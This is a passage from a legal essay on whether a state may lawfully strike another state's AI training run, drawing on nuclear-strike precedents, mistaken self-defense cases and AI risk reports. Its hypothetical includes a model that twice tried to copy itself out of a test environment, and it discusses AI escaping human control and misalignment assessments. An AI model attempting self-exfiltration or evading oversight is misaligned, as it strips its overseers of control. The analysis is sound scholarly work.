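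### Israel's strike in Syria, 2007

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building near Deir ez-Zor in eastern Syria. Israel believed it contained a nearly finished reactor, built with North Korean help to make plutonium for weapons. Israel gave no public explanation at the time and did not acknowledge the strike until 2018. Syria complained that Israeli planes had violated its airspace, denied having a reactor and cleared away the ruins.

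The IAEA had never inspected the building, because Syria had not declared it. In April 2008 the United States published its evidence that the building was a reactor, and inspectors who visited in June found uranium particles. The agency concluded in 2011 that the building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared. Its governing board then reported Syria to the Security Council, which took no action.

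Hardly any government besides North Korea's condemned the strike. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's head, criticized Israel for bombing before inspectors could examine the site and the United States for withholding its intelligence. The reaction was much more muted than in 1981, and some lawyers see this as a sign that governments had come to tolerate such attacks.

Other governments' silence about the strike is poor evidence of a new rule. Israel claimed no legal right to strike, so they had no legal claim to accept. For months they lacked reliable information about what Israel had hit, and Syria did not press for a Council meeting at which they would have had to take a position. Some probably stayed silent because they disliked Syria's government or were relieved that the reactor was gone. The International Law Commission's conditions for treating silence as acceptance were therefore largely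 unmet, as they were after Stuxnet.

The reaction may still show that governments judge a strike less harshly when the target has hidden its project from inspectors. This would not help State A, because State B has not hidden its data center and has no duty to declare it.

### Israel and the United States strike Iran, June 2025

Iran, an NPT member, says its nuclear program is peaceful. But by June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, far above the level ordinary power reactors need and close to the roughly 90 percent typical of weapons. By the IAEA's usual measure, that was enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. On 12 June the agency's board found that Iran had breached its safeguards obligations by failing to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material.

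A state can breach safeguards without having decided to build a bomb. In early 2025, US intelligence agencies judged that Iran could make weapon-usable uranium within days but was at least a year away from a warhead for a ballistic missile and had not decided to build one. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, said after the bombing began that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to make a weapon.

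Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites, missile facilities, military leaders and scientists on 13 June 2025. Its UN ambassador, Danny Danon, forwarded Foreign Minister Gideon Sa'ar's justification in *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (2025). Sa'ar said that intelligence showed Iran speeding up secret weapons work, that Iranian missile and proxy attacks were imminent, and that the two states were already in an armed conflict. Iran had fired hundreds of missiles at Israel in April and October 2024. Sa'ar called the operation "the last window of opportunity to prevent Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons".

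That phrase refers to the last chance to stop Iran from obtaining a weapon, whereas the last-window test discussed earlier concerns the last chance to stop an attack. Sa'ar tried to connect the two by citing Iranian leaders' calls for Israel's destruction. In *Letter dated 13 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative*, Iran's ambassador, Amir Saeid Iravani (2025), had already told the Council that the targets were "peaceful nuclear facilities" and that the attack was an act of aggression.

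On 22 June the United States bombed nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. In its *Letter dated 27 June 2025*, the US Mission to the United Nations claimed collective self-defense, the right to help another state that is lawfully defending itself. The main American claim therefore depended on whether Israel was lawfully defending itself. The United States also wrote that, given Iran's record, there was "no basis to believe that its claims of peaceful nuclear intentions are truthful". State A could not say this about State B, because it accepts that State B is sincere.

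Lawyers who defended Israel did so for different reasons. Schmitt was willing to treat the strikes as anticipatory self-defense under the relaxed version of his test. Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* argues that the nuclear threat was not imminent in June 2025, but that Israel was answering a continuing armed attack because Iran was substantially involved in its proxies' attacks after 7 October 2023. But Finucane objected in Just Security that the American letter did not identify an Iranian armed attack on Israel that the United States was responding to. Iran had last struck Israel directly eight months earlier, which makes it hard to describe so large an operation as a necessary response to those strikes.

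At an emergency Council meeting on 22 June, Algeria, China, Iraq, Pakistan, Russia and Sierra Leone doubted or denied that the American bombing was lawful, and only Israel clearly supported it. A week earlier, the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, had affirmed Israel's right to defend itself without explaining how the law applied to the strikes. The Council adopted nothing. The United States, which had voted in 1981 to condemn a strike on a feared nuclear program, had now carried one out and could veto any resolution criticizing it.

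### The campaign that began in February 2026

The second campaign was much larger. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began air strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and much of the leadership. According to The Algemeiner's *US Legal Adviser Says Iran War Justified by Tehran’s ‘Aggression’ Over Decades* (2026), President Trump said the strikes were meant to destroy Iran's missiles and navy and keep it from getting a nuclear weapon, and he urged Iranians to overthrow their government. L'Orient Today's *At the UN, Tehran condemns strikes on Iran* reports that Iran's foreign minister told the UN the strikes were "a clear act of aggression".

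In its *Letter dated 10 March 2026*, the US Mission to the United Nations again claimed self-defense for both the United States and Israel. It wrote that any analysis of the threat's imminence had to consider Iran's conduct over decades, and it listed attacks going back to the 1979 seizure of the American embassy. It also said that Iran had greatly expanded missile production to shield the rebuilding of its nuclear program, and that the United States had exhausted peaceful measures.

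Six weeks later the State Department's legal adviser published a fuller defense, which the Jewish Virtual Library reproduces as *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026). It treats the February strikes as a new round of a conflict that had never ended, and explicitly does not rely on imminence. It argues that the June 2025 ceasefire was only a pause for negotiations, since both sides kept preparing to fight and neither declared the conflict over. On this view, a state that lawfully began to defend itself need not show before each new operation that another attack is imminent, as long as the conflict continues.

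Finucane answers in Just Security that an existing conflict determines which rules govern the fighting, but not who was entitled to start it. Russia has been in an armed conflict with Ukraine since 2014, but that did not make its 2022 invasion lawful. In a later reply to the legal adviser, also in Just Security, Finucane wrote that the United States still had not shown that Iran had carried out an armed attack on either the United States or Israel that would justify the campaign.

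Finucane's objection is persuasive. The rule about continuing conflicts assumes that the state was lawfully defending itself in the first place. If the June 2025 strikes were unlawful, they could not justify later ones. Otherwise, a government could excuse a whole campaign by starting it illegally. The legal adviser also cites attacks from before June 2025, including more than 100 by Iran and its partners on American forces in Iraq and Syria between 2021 and 2024. But the older the attacks, the harder it is to show that killing Iran's leaders in 2026 was necessary to stop them.

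The claim that diplomacy had failed was also disputed. Shortly before the attack, Omani mediators said technical talks would continue the following week. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had said Iran was "not enriching right now". The director of the US National Counterterrorism Center wrote in his resignation letter in March that Iran had posed no imminent threat.

Some lawyers defended the campaign as self-defense against an imminent threat, a justification Washington later declined to use. The Jerusalem Institute of Justice's *Legal Position* (2026), for example, called it "preemptive self-defense." But Just Security's *Crossroads* article describes a broad consensus among international lawyers that the campaign was unlawful. It reports that even Schmitt, writing with two colleagues before the campaign began, found no justification like the one he had considered in 2025. The June strikes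 had set back Iran's nuclear program, which made a second claim of imminence harder to support.

Governments judged the campaign less harshly than lawyers did. Canada, Australia, Ukraine and Albania supported it. Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and New Zealand backed its political aims without judging its legality. Spain and Italy rejected its legality, France criticized the campaign, and China and Russia condemned it. The African Union condemned both the attack and Iran's response. Iran had lost much sympathy by killing thousands of protesters in January, and it lost more by firing on neighboring countries after the campaign began.

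On 11 March the Security Council voted 13 to none, with China and Russia abstaining, to adopt a resolution condemning Iran's attacks on its neighbors, Mishra (2026) reports in *Security Council adopts Gulf-backed resolution condemning Iran attacks; Russia bid fails*. The text did not mention the American and Israeli strikes, according to AFP's *UN Security Council demands Iran halt attacks on Gulf states* (2026). A Russian draft urging all parties to stop fighting got only four votes. Neither vote amounts to a ruling that the original strikes were lawful, because a state can be the victim of aggression and still respond unlawfully by attacking third countries.

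In June 2026 the United States and Iran reached an initial deal to end the war. AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) reported that the deal would require Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium in return for a sanctions waiver. Fighting resumed within weeks, and in August Reuters' *Iran Says No Progress On Reviving Interim Peace Deal With US* (2026) reported that the two governments were still at odds. By 9 November they were negotiating quietly again, according to Salem's *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (2026).

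Inspectors know less about Iran's nuclear material than they did before the bombing. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported on 19 November that Iran had not let the IAEA into the bombed sites since June 2025, and that its highly enriched uranium remained unaccounted for. The agency also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors had planned to visit it the next day, but Israel began bombing that morning, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

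State A should expect a similar problem, since it might destroy the data center and then lose track of State B's scientists, spare chips and saved copies of the model.

### Has practice changed the law?

States could amend the UN Charter, but that would require approval by two-thirds of members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. They could also change customary law, or agree through their practice on a new reading of Article 51. Either would require governments generally to treat early strikes as lawful, not just fail to stop them.

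The International Court of Justice explained in the Nicaragua case that breaking a rule may leave it intact, because a state that defends its conduct by appealing to an exception within the rule confirms the rule, whether or not the exception applies. The recent strikes fit this reasoning. Israel said in 2025 that Iranian attacks were imminent, and the United States said in 2026 that it was already in a conflict. Neither claimed a general right to bomb any state that might become dangerous.

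The sympathetic reactions of 2026 are also weaker evidence than they seem. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said that classifying the events under international law would have little effect. Belgium's foreign minister accepted that the operation did not comply with the rules but considered it justified for global security. Just Security's *Crossroads* article calls this attitude "illegal but legitimate" and compares it with reactions to NATO's intervention in Kosovo. A government that excuses a strike while accepting that it is illegal does not help to create a new legal right.

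There is some evidence that states' views are shifting, however. Canada and Australia supported the 2026 campaign within hours. The American legal adviser argued in a footnote that a state need not wait until a hostile government has a nuclear missile ready to launch, because the last effective opportunity for defense comes before that government obtains the weapon. This is close to a new rule, and if many governments adopted it, the law on nuclear programs could change. So far only a handful of states have endorsed any last-window test, and the Non-Aligned Movement's 120 members have formally opposed loosening Article 51.

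The same *Crossroads* article considers a more radical right of self-preservation, which would let a state ignore the ordinary limits on force when its existence is at stake. Such a right has obvious appeal when the Security Council is paralyzed and the danger is real. But each government would decide for itself whether its survival was in danger, which is the unreviewable power Chayes warned about. State B could also claim the right and attack State A first to protect itself from the missile strike.

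On balance, powerful states have broken the old rule more openly and with milder consequences, but they have not replaced it. A strong state with loyal allies and an unpopular target may now face little more than criticism. That might reassure State A, but impunity is not a legal justification, and State B might have powerful allies of its own.

### How the AI case differs

Even a new rule for nuclear programs might not cover State B's training run. Nuclear weapons are made to be used against other states or to threaten them. In 2025 and 2026, Israel and the United States tied the danger to the Iranian government's declared hostility, and their argument would have been far weaker against a friendly government with the same uranium. State B threatens nobody, and the disaster State A fears would also kill State B's own people.

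In the nuclear disputes, a treaty, the NPT, also defined what Iraq, Syria and Iran had promised not to do, and IAEA inspectors could measure uranium and report a breach. Inspections did not always establish what a government intended, and Syria hid its reactor for years, but other governments could at least compare the attacker's claims with an independent report. State B's project has no agreed limit and no inspector, so other governments would have to choose between State A's estimate of 10 percent and State B's estimate of 0.1 percent. Even breaking an agreed limit would not be enough to justify force in self-defense, since breaching the NPT is not an armed attack.

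Finally, Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Cuba's protector, the Soviet Union, did, and Kennedy stopped ships and negotiated. His government also considered attacking China's nuclear program before China's first test in 1964, but neither he nor Johnson did. The strikes on Iraq, Syria and Iran are therefore a poor guide to how other governments would judge a missile fired at State B, which could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

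## Does a sincere but mistaken belief justify force?

The governments that invaded Iraq in 2003 were wrong about its weapons, and State A could be wrong about State B's training run. Suppose State A bombs the data center because its leaders sincerely believe the model could escape human control, and researchers who study a surviving copy later conclude that it could not have. To isolate the question of error, assume that a real loss-of-control disaster would have counted as an imminent armed attack by State B, so that State A mistakenly believed it faced such an attack.

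### Justification and excuse

A justification makes an act lawful, while an excuse leaves it unlawful but relieves whoever did it of some or all of the blame. Vidmar (2015), in *The Use of Force and Defences in the Law of State Responsibility*, borrows an example from the lawyer Vaughan Lowe. A country that wants to let ambulance drivers speed on the way to hospital can either write an exemption into the speed limit or keep the limit for everyone and let off drivers who had a good reason to break it. The driver escapes punishment either way, but only the exemption makes the speeding lawful.

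Self-defense under Article 51 is a justification, so State A's strike was lawful if a mistaken belief can satisfy that article. If the mistake only excuses the strike, State A still broke the law, and the consequences are different.

| Question | Strike justified | Strike excused | No defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did State A act unlawfully? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does it owe compensation? | Usually not | Probably | Yes |
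| May State B use force to stop another strike? | No | Yes | Yes |
| May an ally lend State A its airfields? | Yes | Probably not | No |

Teaching slides from the University of Oslo list the same effects in international criminal law, where the distinction between justification and excuse is better developed. Between states, the most dangerous effect is the one on the right to respond with force. Suppose State A's warship has fired one missile at State B's project and is preparing a second. If the strike is justified, State B would have to leave the ship alone, even though its project was harmless, because there is no self-defense against lawful self-defense. If State A has only an excuse, State B may attack the ship to prevent the second missile.

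The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, the standard statement of when states are responsible for breaking international law, do not settle this question. One chapter covers self-defense, necessity, and distress, as when a damaged aircraft lands without permission. Vidmar objects that it mixes justifications with excuses. The articles also leave open whether a state with a valid defense must still compensate for the damage it caused. None of them addresses mistakes of fact, and Hernández Páez (2024), in *Mistake of Fact in Public International Law*, writes of an "apparent silence" about the consequences of such errors.

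Vidmar would use excuses more openly. He argues that governments have at times excused force they knew to be unlawful, and he thinks even anticipatory self-defense might be an excuse. An excuse would leave the ban on force intact, but Vidmar concedes that the lack of a court with compulsory jurisdiction to rule on it is a serious problem. Without such a court, other states, including allies of both sides, would judge State A's excuse.

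### Must the threat be real?

On the strictest view, force is lawful only if the threat was real. Leys takes this to be the normal rule in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*. He reasons that defensive force must be necessary to respond to an armed attack, and a state cannot need to respond to something that did not happen. He relies on the legal scholar David Linnan, who found little precedent or scholarship in favor of mistaken self-defense between states. The wording of Article 51 also supports this view, because it refers to an attack that "occurs", not one that a government believes is occurring. Fairness to State B supports it too, since State B should not have to suffer for State A's error.

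The strict view is hard on careful governments, since a state could act on excellent evidence and still become an aggressor through bad luck. It also seems odd to judge a decision by facts that nobody could have known at the time. A defender of the strict view could reply that it does give leaders guidance, which is to use force only if they are prepared to answer for being wrong.

Others think a reasonable belief is enough. The Tallinn Manual would judge a state's decision by the information it had at the time, not by what came to light afterwards. Australia's attorney general, who endorsed Bethlehem's factors in 2017, also wanted a reasonable and objective judgment based on all the evidence available at the time (Graham, 2024, *The Virginia-Georgetown Manual Concerning the Use of Force Under International Law*). Marko Milanovic tentatively accepts an honest and reasonable mistake, but only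 for on-the-spot reactions of the kind Webster described in the *Caroline* correspondence. State A has had at least 30 days to think, so his exception would probably not cover it.

Under the reasonable-belief view, State A's reasonable mistake would justify the strike, and State B would lose its right of self-defense although it threatened nobody. If State B could defend itself anyway, both states would be using force lawfully against each other. Treating the mistake as an excuse seems better because it avoids both problems. State A would escape some of the blame, but its strike would still be unlawful, so State B could defend itself and claim compensation.

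The most permissive view, which had powerful supporters before 1945, requires only an honest belief. During negotiations over the Kellogg-Briand Pact, the 1928 treaty renouncing war, US Secretary of State Frank Kellogg wrote that each nation "alone is competent to decide" whether it must fight in self-defense. The argument for this view is that no government will let outsiders risk its survival, especially those who cannot see its intelligence.

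Leys recounts an episode from the Cuban missile crisis that makes the honest-belief view look alarming. On 27 October 1962 American warships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. Its officers had heard nothing from their commanders for two days, the temperature on board had reached 45 degrees Celsius, and the crew thought the Americans were trying to kill them. The submarine carried nuclear torpedoes. Vasili Arkhipov, the second-in-command, refused to agree to a launch because he did not believe they were under attack. If his colleagues had prevailed, their nuclear strike would have been lawful under an honest-belief test, provided it was proportionate. Given what they knew, they might have had an argument even under a reasonable-belief test.

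National criminal laws do not settle the matter, because they also differ, as the provisions collected in the University of Nottingham's *Mistake of fact* show. Lesotho's penal code judges people as if the facts had been what they honestly believed. Uganda's code requires the belief to be reasonable as well. Latvia treats imagined self-defense as real only if the defender could not have known better. These rules determine whether a person is punished, and a court would understandably hesitate to imprison somebody for an honest mistake. That concern does not arise when a state owes money for a destroyed building.

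### Nuremberg and the oil platforms

Germany's defense lawyers made a version of Kellogg's argument at Nuremberg, saying that Germany alone could decide whether it had needed to invade Norway in April 1940. The tribunal answered in 1946 that a claim of self-defense "must ultimately be subject to investigation and adjudication" if international law was ever to be enforced. It then examined the evidence. Britain and France had been preparing to land in Norway, as documents Germany captured later proved. But the tribunal found that Germany had invaded to gain bases for attacking them, under plans drawn up well before the Allied plans. It therefore rejected the claim of self-defense, even though the threat was partly real.

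Under the Nuremberg judgment, an attacker cannot be the final judge of its own claim of self-defense. The tribunal did not decide whether the threat must be real or the attacker's belief in it need only be reasonable, and Germany's claim would have failed either test.

The Oil Platforms judgment of 2003 is stricter. The United States had attacked Iranian oil platforms, and a 1955 treaty between the two countries allowed measures "necessary to protect" a party's essential security interests. The United States argued that it had considered the attacks necessary in good faith and that the International Court of Justice should allow it some discretion. The court replied that the requirement of necessity in self-defense is "strict and objective" and leaves no room for discretion.

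The Court also demanded strong proof. After a mine damaged an American warship in 1988, searchers found mines nearby whose serial numbers matched those of mines aboard an Iranian vessel. The judges called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", since Iraq had been laying mines as well. They gave little weight to shipping-industry publications that blamed Iran for the earlier missile attack, because many reports may repeat a single source. A threat by Iran's president three months before that attack did not prove that Iran had carried it out either. Because the burden of proof was on the United States, these gaps counted against it.

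But "objective" can refer to the facts as they were or to the facts as a reasonable government would have seen them. The United States insisted that Iran had fired the missile and laid the mine. It never argued that it had made a reasonable mistake, so the judges did not have to decide how to treat one. They also did not say how strong the evidence had to be, which Judge Rosalyn Higgins criticized in a separate opinion. The case does establish that a government can lose because it cannot prove its belief, even if the belief was true.

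Some treaty clauses, which lawyers call self-judging, expressly leave a decision to the government concerned. For example, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the 1947 treaty on world trade, lets a state take certain actions "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice noted that a treaty between the United States and Nicaragua lacked those words, and concluded that judges could review what was necessary. Article 51 of the UN Charter, which covers self-defense, also lacks those words.

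Even under a self-judging clause, a government's discretion has limits. Russia relied on the trade agreement's security exception to restrict goods moving from Ukraine through its territory. In 2019, a World Trade Organization panel held that it could check whether an emergency existed and whether Russia had acted in good faith. Even if Article 51 contained the words "considers necessary", State A would still have to show that it was sincere.

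### Mistakes by the attacker's own AI

Governments may soon let AI systems decide when to return fire. A state might, for example, station armed underwater drones off its coast with orders to answer any attack, and the drones might mistake the peaceful passage of two foreign warships for an attack and sink them. Legal scholars have written little about such errors, but they tentatively conclude that the use of force is justified only if the state acted in good faith and in an objectively reasonable way.

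For the drones, this would mean training them on enough good data, testing them under realistic conditions and checking before deployment that they would use only necessary and proportionate force. A stricter standard, an "abundance of caution", would also require the state to try to hack its own drones and test them against a simulated adversary. The state would have to prove afterwards that it had taken this care. Even then, it might owe compensation, because the loss falls on a country that did nothing to cause it.

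In the drone case, the attacker's own AI makes the mistake, whereas State A would be mistaken about another state's AI. The general standard still applies, because it comes from the law of self-defense and does not depend on whether a machine or a cabinet made the error. The detailed precautions apply less well, because a government can test its own drones repeatedly before deploying them, but State A cannot run State B's unfinished model to see how it behaves. State A can only test its own reasoning, for instance by asking a second team of scientists to look for flaws in the 10 percent estimate and by checking how well its forecasters predicted the behavior of earlier models.

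Leys expects autonomous weapons to push the law toward objective tests, because investigators can ask a soldier what she thought she saw but cannot get a comparable answer from a complex AI system. This reasoning would apply much more closely to State A if an AI forecasting system had produced the estimate. State A would then have to explain why it trusted the system. If it could say only that the system had returned a figure of 10 percent, it would have a weak claim to be acting reasonably.

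The kind of error also differs. The drones misread something happening in front of them, and anyone could later establish that the warships were passing peacefully. State A would be predicting an event months away, and proof that it had handled its data carefully would not show that anyone can reliably make such a prediction.

### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. Its captain, who was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending to attack. The ship's own radar had recorded an aircraft climbing in a commercial air corridor, as the Los Angeles Times' *The Bill Comes Due on Iran Air 655* reported a year later, but crew members had given him the wrong information. He had only minutes to decide, and the aircraft had not answered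 repeated radio warnings.

The United States called the shooting a lawful act of self-defense. Iran said in its memorial to the International Court of Justice that the shooting violated the most fundamental principles of international law. Iran later told the court that the United States was still defending its conduct as self-defense or as a measure to protect its essential security interests. The judges never ruled on either argument. According to the pleadings published in the court's *Case Concerning the Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988* (2000), the two governments agreed to end the case in 1996. The United States paid 61.8 million dollars to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting liability.

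The attack on the airliner was unlawful if only a real threat justifies force, because nobody on it was attacking anyone, but lawful if an honest belief is enough. A reasonable-belief test gives no clear answer, partly because it is unclear whose belief counts. The captain may have acted reasonably on what his crew told him. But the crew also acted for the United States, and it is hard to call a government's belief reasonable when its own equipment was displaying the correct information. American officials acknowledged in 1992 that the *Vincennes* had been in Iranian waters, which suggests that the United States had helped to create the emergency.

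The official inquiries did not resolve this question. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Legal Issues*, a study of the case, reports that the US Navy and the International Civil Aviation Organization both attributed the shooting to a reasonable mistake. But RMLNLU Law Review's *The Downing of Flight PS752* (2021) finds that the case left the United States' legal obligations toward Iran unclear. In the Security Council, Britain, France, Japan and several other governments seemed to accept that such an error might not make the United States legally responsible. The Council expressed distress and regret but did not condemn anyone.

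RMLNLU Law Review concludes that a customary rule accepting honest and reasonable mistakes is "emerging" at best, because governments have responded inconsistently. In its main case, Iran was the state that made the mistake. In January 2020 Iranian forces, expecting American retaliation for a missile attack hours earlier, shot down a Ukrainian airliner and killed 176 people. Iran admitted the error and offered compensation, but Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom sued it in 2023.

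Payments after a mistake are hard to interpret. In 1904 a Russian fleet on its way to fight Japan fired on British fishing boats in the North Sea, mistaking them for torpedo boats. An international commission found the firing unjustified but declined to discredit the admiral, and Russia paid about £66,000. The mistake seems to have excused the admiral without justifying the firing. The American payment of 1996 may have reflected the same view, or it may have been a gesture of sympathy that conceded nothing about the law. Leys discusses a proposal by law professor Rebecca Crootof to make such payments routine for harm done by autonomous weapons. A state would compensate victims without accepting moral blame, which could make it easier for both governments to step back from a wider conflict.

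### The al-Shifa factory

The decision to bomb the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan is more like State A's than the *Vincennes* captain's was, because it took days rather than minutes. On 7 August 1998 al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing 224 people. Thirteen days later American cruise missiles struck al-Qaeda camps in Afghanistan and destroyed the factory in Khartoum. American officials said the factory was linked to Osama bin Laden and was helping to make the nerve agent VX. Their main physical evidence was a soil sample taken near the factory, which they said contained a chemical used to make VX.

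The United States reported the strikes to the Security Council on the same day. In a letter that Graham quotes, it claimed "convincing evidence" that terrorists were preparing further attacks from the same facilities. But the evidence against the factory soon looked weak. Al-Shifa had been producing a large share of Sudan's medicines, and some American officials had not known it made any. Sudan asked the Security Council to send investigators, but the Council never did. The US commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 later found no independent evidence to support the CIA's assessment, although senior officials still defended the decision.

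The embassy bombings were real attacks, so any mistake was about the target. On the strict view, the United States had to show that the factory really was helping to prepare such attacks, which it never did in public. If an honest belief is enough, the strike would be lawful, since nobody has shown that President Clinton and his advisers were insincere. On the reasonable-belief view, the United States had to act as a careful government would have with one disputed soil sample and nearly two weeks. Such a government would at least have found out what else the factory made. It might also have asked for an inspection, though Sudan could have used the warning to remove incriminating material.

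No court tested the evidence. The factory's owner sued in the United States, but the judges declined to review a president's decision to use force. State A can take little comfort from this, because Sudan could neither retaliate against the United States nor make it disclose its intelligence. State B has nuclear weapons and might retaliate before State A could explain itself.

### Proving a case that rests on secret intelligence

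There is no agreed standard of proof for self-defense. In 1949, in a dispute over mines that had damaged British warships near Albania, the International Court of Justice said that such a grave charge against a state required a high degree of certainty. Mary Ellen O'Connell, an American law professor, has proposed "clear and convincing" evidence, a standard well above a slight balance of probability but below the certainty needed for a criminal conviction. Graham's survey of government and expert positions includes a similar range. France holds that a state may respond to an imminent cyberattack only if the attack is certain, and a 2009 inquiry into the war between Russia and Georgia said the coming attack had to be "objectively verifiable". Graham warns that a state that misjudges its intelligence may face the charge that its own force was unlawful because there was no armed attack.

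Secrecy makes any of these standards hard to apply. Suppose State A's best evidence comes from an engineer inside State B's project, who reports that a smaller version of the model twice tried to copy itself out of a test environment. Publishing the report could get the engineer killed and end State A's access to the project. Keeping it secret would leave other governments with only State A's word, and governments have been less willing to accept such claims since the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which was justified by faulty intelligence about weapons.

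The Chatham House Principles, which a group of mostly British international lawyers drew up in 2005, call for a state to publish its evidence as far as it reasonably can, but accept that some intelligence must stay secret. They also expect governments to have proper internal procedures for checking intelligence, and they place a heavier burden on a state the more far-reaching and irreversible its action is. By this standard, destroying a data center in a nuclear-armed country would require very strong evidence, while temporarily disconnecting it would require less, if that amounted to force at all.

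State A could release the technical results without saying how it got them, or show the full report to scientists from governments that both sides trust. In 1962 the United States showed the Security Council its aerial photographs of the missile sites in Cuba, and the photographs were persuasive because experts elsewhere could examine them. State A should also keep what records it can. Leys notes that a drone that destroys itself on impact may destroy the data that would have justified its attack. A missile that destroyed the data center could also destroy the test logs.

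These steps could convince outsiders that the engineer's report is genuine. The outsiders would then know that a smaller model twice tried to escape from a test, but they would still have to decide how likely the larger model is to cause a disaster and how much risk is too much.

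## Can a reasonable-belief test settle a disagreement about AI risk?

Even if experts from neutral countries confirmed State A's evidence, the two governments might still disagree about whether State B should go ahead. Judges could use a reasonable-belief test to reject a careless estimate of the danger, but they could not use it to decide how much danger State B may impose on the rest of the world. At present they would also struggle to choose between two careful estimates.

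### Facts, predictions and tolerances

Some of the disagreement is about facts an inspector could check today, such as how many chips the data center contains, whether it is connected to the internet, and whether a smaller version of the model tried twice to copy itself out of a test environment, as State A's informant reports.

The predictions start from these facts but go well beyond them. Suppose State A's scientists reach their 10 percent by multiplying three estimates: a 50 percent chance that the finished model will try to escape, a 40 percent chance that it will get past State B's safeguards if it tries, and a 50 percent chance that nobody will then stop it before it causes a disaster. State B's scientists put each of these chances at 10 percent, which gives 0.1 percent overall. The two teams differ by at most a factor of five on any one estimate, but their results differ by a factor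 of one hundred. An outside expert might find all six estimates defensible.

Finally, each government has a limit on the risk it will accept. Suppose State A will accept up to a 0.01 percent chance of worldwide disaster, and State B up to 1 percent. If the disaster would kill 80 million people, State A's limit amounts to 8,000 expected deaths and State B's to 800,000. Combining each estimate with each limit gives four results.

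| | State A's limit (0.01 percent) | State B's limit (1 percent) |
|---|---|---|
| State A's estimate (10 percent) | Stop | Stop |
| State B's estimate (0.1 percent) | Stop | Go ahead |

If State B accepted State A's estimate of 10 percent, it would stop the project, because its own limit is 1 percent. State A would still object if it accepted State B's estimate of 0.1 percent, which is ten times State A's limit of 0.01 percent. The two governments could therefore agree about the science and remain in conflict whenever their shared estimate fell between 0.01 and 1 percent.

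Averaging the estimates would not reliably help. Their ordinary average is about 5 percent, and State B would stop at that level of risk. Forecasters often prefer the geometric mean for figures this far apart, and here it is 1 percent, exactly State B's limit.

State B may care about human life as much as State A does and still set a higher limit, because it expects the model to design drugs that will save two million of its citizens. State A expects to get few of those drugs, but its people would die in the disaster like everyone else.

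### What judges could examine

Judges could examine the facts much as they would in any other dispute about force. They could also check how State A reached its prediction, for example whether its scientists considered contrary evidence and how accurate their earlier forecasts were. A figure that a minister had made up would fail the test. But if two careful teams disagreed, judges might have to accept both estimates, because the same evidence can support more than one reasonable belief.

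The test also fits State A's beliefs badly. The captain of the *Vincennes* believed that an aircraft was attacking his ship. State A sees only a 10 percent chance that the training run will cause a disaster, but believes that nobody should take that risk. That belief is partly a value judgment, so even perfect evidence that the risk was 10 percent would not prove that it was too high.

Later events would probably not reveal who was right either. Suppose a neutral observer considers the two estimates equally likely to be correct, and State B then completes the run without trouble. That outcome was 90 percent likely if State A's estimate was correct and 99.9 percent likely if State B's was. The observer should now favor State B's estimate, but only by about 53 percent to 47.

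Courts and regulators decide how much risk is acceptable in other settings. In a negligence case, a judge decides how much danger a careful driver may impose on pedestrians, and regulators set numerical safety limits for nuclear reactors. They can do this because a legislature has given them authority over everyone involved. Nobody has comparable authority over States A and B, and the law of self-defense contains no figure for the acceptable risk of an accident abroad. A judge who adopted State A's limit would be making a new rule on AI safety.

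### Can anyone measure the danger yet?

If scientists had an accepted way to measure the danger, State A could at least win the argument about predictions. The best public evidence on whether they have one comes from AI developers and the outside groups that check their work.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the risks from the company's own models, expresses many of its conclusions in words rather than numbers. For example, the company considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that it has not noticed. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary written for cybersecurity specialists, the company raised its rating for this kind of risk from "very low" to "low". Such words would not help States A and B settle their disagreement, because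 an official in State B could call a 0.1 percent chance of worldwide disaster low while an official in State A called the same chance intolerable.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the assessment for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They put much less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and training, thought its evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk. State B is trying to build a more capable model, so the review should give it little reassurance. Anthropic itself warns that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

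Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR had much more access for a later study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because AI systems that improve other AI systems could increase the danger faster than people can check it. Yet METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it. If the company's own researchers were that uncertain, State A's spies are unlikely to interpret such evidence any better.

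METR published its main conclusions but not most of the evidence it had found most informative, which Anthropic redacted to avoid helping other developers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. State A could accurately cite the review's finding about the threshold, and State B could accurately cite its finding of low risk.

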